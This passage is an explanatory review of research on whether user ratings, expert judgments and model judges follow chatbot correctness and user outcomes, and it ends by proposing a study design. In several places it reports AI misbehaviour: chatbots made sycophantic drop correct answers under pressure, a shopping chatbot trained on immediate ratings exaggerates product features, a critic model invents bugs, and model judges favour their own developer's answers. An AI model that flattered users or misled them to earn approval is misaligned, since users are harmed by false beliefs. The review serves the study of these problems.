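When the chatbot is wrong, the user's result depends on whether they check its answer. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested this with 199 people and six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. Each person saw a chatbot's answer to every question, with three answers randomly chosen to be correct and three to be wrong. About half the participants used a neutral chatbot. The rest used a warm one that gave the same answers with emojis, praise and a friendly closing line. People could ask the chatbot more questions or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

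Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on personal habit. Eighty-two people consulted ordinary websites or other non-AI sources for all six questions, and 63 never did. Those who already trusted chatbots were less likely to check. The correctness of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether people checked it (p = 0.92).

In the experiment by Al-Maskari and colleagues, people with a poor search engine typed more queries, presumably because they could see that the results were bad. But the chatbot's users did not try harder when they most needed to. A correct answer from the chatbot raised the odds of a correct final answer almost eightfold, so its errors often led users to wrong answers.

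Checking ordinary websites was not associated with better accuracy, but this may not apply widely because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict. They also took each wrong answer from the most common misleading search results, so someone who looked up the question could easily find the same wrong answer. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate overall, but they were no more accurate on the questions for which they consulted them more than usual, so the advantage may have come from the kind of people they were.

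People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its correct ones.

The warm tone roughly doubled the odds that someone would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.03). The researchers treat this as evidence that warmth makes people rely on chatbots too much. But the estimated effect on agreement with correct answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057), so warmth may make people agree more whether the answer is right or wrong. It had no significant effect on people's accuracy. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the extra agreement would help about as often as it hurt. Both versions had the same content, so the experiment doesn't measure any errors that training for warmth adds to a model.

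The experiment measured people's general trust in chatbots, not which chatbot they preferred. That trust helped them when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

### Feeling faster and being faster

The best-known comparison of perceived and measured benefit comes from software development. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced open-source developers list tasks from their own projects, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. On average, the developers believed AI had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points.

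The slowdown is probably out of date. METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. The ten developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both intervals include zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 by hand.

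People's enthusiasm for AI can therefore distort an experiment as well as a rating. Refusing to work without AI shows a strong preference for it. By 2026 that preference may well reflect real savings, but it could also reflect how much more pleasant the work feels, and the experiment could not separate the two.

Surveys can't separate actual benefits from perceived ones either. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about AI's effect on their work. The median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. Seven people gave at least two estimates of a tenfold or greater gain in value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. *The efficiency-gain illusion*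 (2026) also reports that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks.

These studies compare working with AI to working without it, so they don't show that people would pick the worse of two assistants. Someone who overestimates every assistant by the same amount would still rank them correctly. The results are evidence against treating user satisfaction as proof that a product saves time, and weaker evidence about leaderboards.

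### The comparison that is rarely run

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared versions of GPT-5.4-mini instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic with a baseline given no such instructions. After a simulated user repeatedly pushed wrong answers, the objective version was still right on 81.9% of questions, the baseline on 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version on 8.7%. On ordinary exam questions, all four versions scored about the same.

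Two hundred people then each used one version of the chatbot to discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week. They rated the objective version lowest for satisfaction, at 3.76 out of 5 compared with 4.41 for the baseline. Another 198 people used the chatbots for feedback on emails they had written. Their final drafts, scored by a language model, did not differ significantly in quality between versions.

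The version that best resisted false claims was the least popular, and made no detectable difference to people's writing. But the accuracy figures, the ratings and the writing scores came from three different tasks. The policy questions had no correct answers, so the people who rated the objective version had little chance to benefit from its accuracy. They may also have disliked its tone. Sycophancy seems to matter on harder tasks. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices debugging machine-learning programs did poorly with a highly sycophantic chatbot, and most participants said they hadn't noticed the sycophancy.

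| Study | Benchmark accuracy | What people thought | Result on a task | Who used what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and colleagues | yes | helpfulness, suggestions accepted | yes | one model each |
| Balepur and colleagues | no | choice between two plans | yes | one plan per question |
| Bean and colleagues | yes | general trust in chatbots | yes | one model each, or none |
| Yazan and colleagues | no | general trust in chatbots | yes | one tone each |
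| METR, early 2025 trial | no | estimated time saved | yes | everyone worked with and without AI |
| Naveed and Fain | yes | satisfaction, trust, respect | yes, from other people | one version each |

None of these studies had the same people use two chatbots, rate both, and complete tasks with both that researchers could score. An experiment by Liang and colleagues, summarised by Yazan and colleagues, came close. People used both Bing Chat and Bing's ordinary search engine across 24 tasks. They were more satisfied with the chatbot and felt more successful with it, but performed no better. A comparison of two chatbots should look for the same pattern, although Bing Chat did save people effort.

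People can't be tested twice on the same question, because they know the answer the second time. For this reason, Balepur and colleagues gave each person only one plan per question. The usual solution is to use different questions and vary which question goes with which chatbot. In *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026), every participant used three assistants, each for a different task, and the researchers balanced the order and the combinations across participants.

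Such an experiment need not be very large. Suppose people answer 60% of questions correctly with chatbot A and 50% with chatbot B, and each person answers ten questions with each. With about 40 people, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the gap were only five percentage points, it would need about 155 people for the same chance. It would need more people, and especially more questions, if the benefit varied between questions, as it did between topics in the first search experiment.

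Testing a leaderboard would take more than two chatbots, because with only two, ratings and results would agree on the order half the time by chance. A convincing test would need perhaps a dozen, including several with similar benchmark scores, since people can probably tell a very weak model from a very strong one without a leaderboard.

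## Which ways of collecting judgments follow correctness more closely?

Measuring what people get done with a chatbot is slow and expensive, so developers will probably keep relying on quicker judgments. Raters can miss errors when they are asked a broader question than whether the answer is correct, can't tell what is true, or give the rating before finding out. Researchers have tried changing the rating process to address each of these problems, and most of the changes take more time per answer.

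### Rating truthfulness separately

The simplest change is to ask raters which answer is more truthful as well as which is better overall. A rater who enjoyed a friendly answer can still record that the other one had the facts right. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected such ratings in *PRIMEAPE* for 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, one of 15 annotators compared the answers on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, checked facts where necessary, and explained every choice.

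The annotators called truthfulness a tie in 72.4% of all pairs and 85.7% of the English ones, but overall quality a tie in only 13.8%. In English, at least five in six of the overall preferences therefore came from pairs that tied on truthfulness, so something other than truthfulness must have decided them.

This makes truthfulness ratings expensive. A comparison took 12 minutes on average and annotators earned $25 an hour, so each comparison cost about $5. Collecting 1,000 English preferences on truthfulness would take about 7,000 comparisons and $35,000, while 1,000 preferences on overall quality would take about 1,200 comparisons and $6,000. Annotators could fill in a form faster if it covered only truthfulness, but they would still have to compare about six times as many pairs as for overall quality.

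Ties were common partly because the questions were easy to check. Mikhailov and colleagues chose questions that need little specialist knowledge, and annotators rejected any that would take more than 15 minutes to verify. This excluded many of the questions where readers are most likely to miss an error.

Annotators' habits probably mattered too. Six of the languages had nearly the same 20 questions and the same five models, yet truthfulness ties ranged from 28.0% in Yoruba to 98.8% in Spanish. The models may make more mistakes in Yoruba, but annotators also called naturalness a tie in 95.1% of French pairs and 2.5% of Hindi pairs, which is hard to explain by the answers alone. Each pair had only one annotator, so agreement between annotators can't be measured.

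A tie can also mean that both answers are right or that both are wrong. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images, annotators avoided this ambiguity by marking each answer correct or incorrect before giving a preference. With clearer instructions, all three annotators agreed on correctness 75% of the time, up from 61%. If they made mistakes independently and equally often, each was right about 85% of the time before the change and about 91% after. These estimates are optimistic because annotators can also agree on the same mistake.

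### Expert raters

Asking raters a separate question about truthfulness helps little if they can't tell which answer is true. Experts know more, but they can also judge by appearances. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers judge AI-written legal work, such as a chart comparing financing options for a company's board. A model had written three versions of each piece, following instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate in depth, precision, completeness and other respects.

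When the lawyers compared two pieces, they chose the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. When they scored pieces against a checklist written by legal experts, the piece from the higher level scored higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The checklist also took longer, with a median of 4.7 minutes per evaluation, compared with 1.9 minutes for comparing two pieces.

But the better pieces were usually longer. For 300 further comparisons, Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the weaker piece to reverse which one was longer. They estimated that about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that part of the advantage, the lawyers would have chosen the better piece about 56% of the time, which is close to the checklist's result. Part of the association may be legitimate, since careful legal work covers more exceptions.

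A model was told to write the pieces at different quality levels, and nobody verified that the "excellent" ones were more accurate. The study is therefore a better test of whether lawyers recognise thorough work than of whether they catch false statements. The lawyers spent 242 hours on it, worth an estimated $48,500.

Experts seem to be stricter than other raters. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy, and their agreement with the experts was low (a median of 0.33, where 1 is perfect). Lay readers are similarly generous towards poor medical answers, although this study measured judgments of empathy rather than correctness.

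### Sources, time and checking each claim

Raters can also look up what they don't know. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways for people to label pairs of answers used to train a reward model. From a baseline of 71.0, the model's average benchmark score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 when they also had guidelines for the particular question, and by 3.2 when they followed a full checking procedure. That procedure required them to check factual claims with a search engine and test code by running it, and allowed them to get help from chatbots.

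This is good evidence that checking produces better labels. It is less clear how much of the gain was in accuracy, since some of the benchmarks measure agreement with people's preferences.

Raters can go further and check an answer sentence by sentence, which makes it harder for a good general impression to hide a false claim. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. People recruited online could research each sentence before classing it as accurate or inaccurate. They were right on 75.1% of the sentences, measured against labels from more careful raters. The majority verdict of several people was right on 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims and searched for evidence on each was right on 87.7%.

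The fact-checker did much worse on the 280 sentences it was least sure about. It judged 60.5% of them correctly, while the majority verdict among people was correct for 71.3%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy reached 91.3% when people could also see the search results and quotations the fact-checker had found.

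Seeing the fact-checker's verdict and reasoning made raters more accurate on sentences the fact-checker had got right but less accurate on those it had got wrong. Showing raters only the evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the fact-checker was right, with no measurable drop where it was wrong.

In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy rose to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped, and seeing the fact-checker's full output made raters less accurate. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice. But the raters also worked more slowly, at 13 sentences an hour instead of 25 in the first round, so some of the improvement may have come from taking more time.

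At those speeds, one person would need 50 to 90 minutes to check a 20-sentence answer. Checking sentences also doesn't reveal what the answer left out.

### Critiques written by a model

A model can speed up checking by pointing out possible errors to the rater. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model, CriticGPT, to criticise program code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, so they knew which bugs it contained. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, even though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example.

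McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater read the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without critiques, second raters gave much lower ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, and some raters may have accepted a mistaken critique.

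CriticGPT's main drawback was false alarms. It invented bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than people did. People working with it raised fewer false alarms than it did alone, but more than people working without it. Critiques with more claims included more real bugs, but also more imaginary ones.

Even a fairly good critic can give mostly false alarms when serious errors are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers contain a serious error, and the critic flags 80 of those along with 180 of the 900 sound answers. Only 31% of its warnings are right, and a rater who believed them all would mark down more than twice as many sound answers as flawed ones.

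CriticGPT is far behind current models, so its error rates are out of date. Raters' tendency to trust the critic too much may persist, since the later DeepMind experiments found it with a newer model. In those experiments, raters who saw AI arguments for both possible verdicts did significantly worse than those who saw only the evidence. McAleese and colleagues also did not test their assumption that a chatbot trained on assisted ratings would be better.

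### Rating after the outcome

These methods all help people judge an answer before anyone has used it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead delayed the rating until the rater knew the outcome. Their chatbot advised shoppers who could learn the products' features only by asking it. A shopper might, for example, need a television with 8K resolution.

A rating given straight after the conversation depends on what the shopper now believes, and the chatbot can influence that by exaggerating. In simplified form, the two kinds of rating aim at

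$$V_{before}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\,[U(s)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_{after}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\,[U(s)]$$

Here *s* is a possible situation, such as which televisions have 8K resolution, and *U(s)* is how well off the shopper would be in it. The first value is an average over *b*, the shopper's beliefs after the conversation. The second is an average over *P*, a simulation of the outcome that doesn't draw on what the chatbot told the shopper. A false claim can change *b* but not *P*, so training on the later rating no longer rewards the chatbot for raising false hopes.

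Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models on both kinds of rating, using a larger Llama model to simulate the shopper and the outcomes. They then had 200 people shop with the resulting chatbots. After rating the chatbot, buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, rated the chatbot again, and decided whether to keep the purchase.

| Results with real shoppers | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
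|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A person's benefit was −1 if they bought a product without the required feature, 0 if they bought nothing, and 1 if they bought the cheapest suitable product. People gave both chatbots almost the same immediate ratings, but benefited far more from the one trained on later ratings. That chatbot also did better on general tests of hallucination, although it was trained only on shopping. It averaged 0.50, compared with 0.43 for the other chatbot and 0.44 for the original model.

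Hindsight ratings suit shopping because each shopper had one clear requirement and the researchers had a table of every product's true features. In other areas, outcomes can take years or depend on luck. Yang and colleagues point out that a strong legal brief can fail because the facts are against the client. Simulated outcomes can also mislead, because a simulator that makes the same mistake about a medicine as the chatbot would predict a good result from bad advice. Hindsight ratings are therefore most useful where the outcome is quick and clear, as with a purchase or a household repair.

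### Automatic checks

When a computer can check an answer, as it often can in mathematics and programming, people don't need to rate it. Training a chatbot on the results of these checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it keeps the chatbot from being rewarded for wrong answers that sound good. The checks take little effort to run, but someone has to write the tests and reference answers first.

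These checks leave out a lot. A student who asks for help with an equation needs a sound explanation, but a check on the final answer gives full credit for the right number even if the reasoning is faulty. Tests of a program don't show whether another programmer could understand it, and they can be too easy, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Most advice and explanations can't be checked this way because they have no answer key.

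Developers can combine automatic checks with preference ratings. For instance, they could discard every program that fails its tests and ask people which of the remaining programs is easiest to read. People would then rate only qualities they are well placed to judge.

### Model judges

Using a language model as the judge costs far less than paying people. Mikhailov and colleagues made 396,900 calls to model judges for an estimated $660, or about a sixth of a cent each.

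Model judges follow correctness best when they can work out the answer themselves. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report results on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in which one answer is known to be correct. OpenAI's o3-mini, an early reasoning model, chose the correct answer in every coding pair and 87.5% of the mathematics pairs, but only 67.5% of the knowledge pairs. The older GPT-4o got 50.6% of those right, about the same as guessing. Current models get more facts right, but a judge can still miss a chatbot's mistake if both lack the same knowledge.

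Model judges show some of the same biases as people, often more strongly. In PRIMEAPE, people chose the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons, and the twelve model judges did so in 64.9%. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that chatbot judges chose the sycophantic answer much more often than people did.

Model judges also have biases. When Mikhailov and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, the judges picked whichever came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2%. Some of the stronger judges, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed almost no such bias. Many judges also favoured answers from their own developer's models. Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 preferred OpenAI's answers 12 percentage points more often than people did, partly because it rewarded refusals more often.

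Language is another source of error. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked model judges to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to multiple-choice questions. The judges were least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. When one answer was in English and the other was not, most judges leaned towards the English one, whether or not it was correct.

Combining several model judges is of limited help because they tend to make the same mistakes. The majority vote of the five best judges in PRIMEAPE agreed with the annotators slightly less than the best single judge did. Asking judges for reasons does not guard against these mistakes either. When a judge disagreed with the annotator, human readers found that its explanation supported its own verdict 87% of the time. But a "mistake" here means disagreeing with one annotator, and the judge may sometimes have been right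 about truthfulness.

### Choosing a measure and testing it

Search researchers learned that a score suited to one task can be a poor guide to another. The same applies to chatbots.

| Request | A suitable measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A date or a name | match with a reference answer | errors in the reference |
| A long explanation | a check of each claim, and a list of points it should cover | whether the reader can follow it |
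| A program | tests, then a programmer's reading | situations that nobody tested |
| Advice that someone will act on | what the person decides, or a rating after the outcome | slow effects and luck |
| A name for a cat | preference | other people's tastes |

A measure that looks suitable can still fail, so before relying on it, developers should check whether people get more tasks right with the chatbots that score higher.

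Researchers comparing rating methods should report results by question, because an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose that raters pick the correct answer 70% of the time under each of two methods. Under the first, they do so on every kind of question. Under the second, they are right 90% of the time on three-quarters of the questions, but only 10% of the time on the rest, where a popular misconception sounds better than the truth. With more votes, the majority verdict becomes right on almost every question under the first method, but reliably wrong on a quarter of them under the second.

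An average agreement rate can hide much lower agreement on a particular topic in a particular language. GPT-4o-mini agreed with PRIMEAPE's annotators on 46.6% of judgments overall, but on only 6% of safety judgments in Yoruba.

### A study of preference, correctness and outcome

The shopping experiment recorded people's ratings before and after the outcome, and what they gained, but it compared only two chatbots, and each shopper used only one per scenario. A larger study could have each person use and compare two chatbots. It might recruit 600 people and test 12 chatbots, several with similar benchmark scores, on 60 questions with known answers. The questions could cover facts, fictional medical cases and small practical problems.

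1. Each participant works on six questions with one chatbot and six different questions with another, for up to five minutes each and with the web available. The researchers balance the order and the pairings.
2. After each question, the participant rates the chatbot's answer for truthfulness and overall quality, then submits their own final answer.
3. After all twelve questions, the participant says which chatbot they prefer. They also vote on six pairs of stored answers to other questions, as they would on a leaderboard.
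4. Only then do they learn the correct answers and rate both chatbots again.

The researchers would have to withhold the correct answers until the end, because a participant who learned early that a chatbot had been wrong would rate its later answers with that in mind. Checkers would judge the correctness of each chatbot answer without knowing which chatbot wrote it, and the researchers would score participants' own answers against the key.

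To avoid too many ties on truthfulness, the researchers could choose half of the stored pairs so that exactly one answer in each pair is correct. Those pairs would give 1,800 votes for measuring how often people pick the correct answer. The other half, drawn at random, would be used to rank the chatbots.

For each question, the researchers could then see whether the chatbot was right, whether the participant rated it highly, and whether the participant ended up with the right answer. If ratings followed correctness but participants' own answers did not, the problem would be how people use good answers, as it largely was in the medical study by Bean and colleagues. If participants answered more questions correctly with the more accurate chatbots but didn't rate those chatbots higher, the problem would be the ratings.

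Each chatbot would have 600 attempts, enough to detect a difference of roughly eight percentage points between two chatbots. If the benefit varied a lot between questions, the study could detect only larger differences. With 12 chatbots, the rank correlation between preference and success would have to reach about 0.59 to be statistically significant, so the study could miss a moderate correlation. Paid participants may also check answers more carefully than they would at home, which would make the ratings look more reliable than they are in everyday use.
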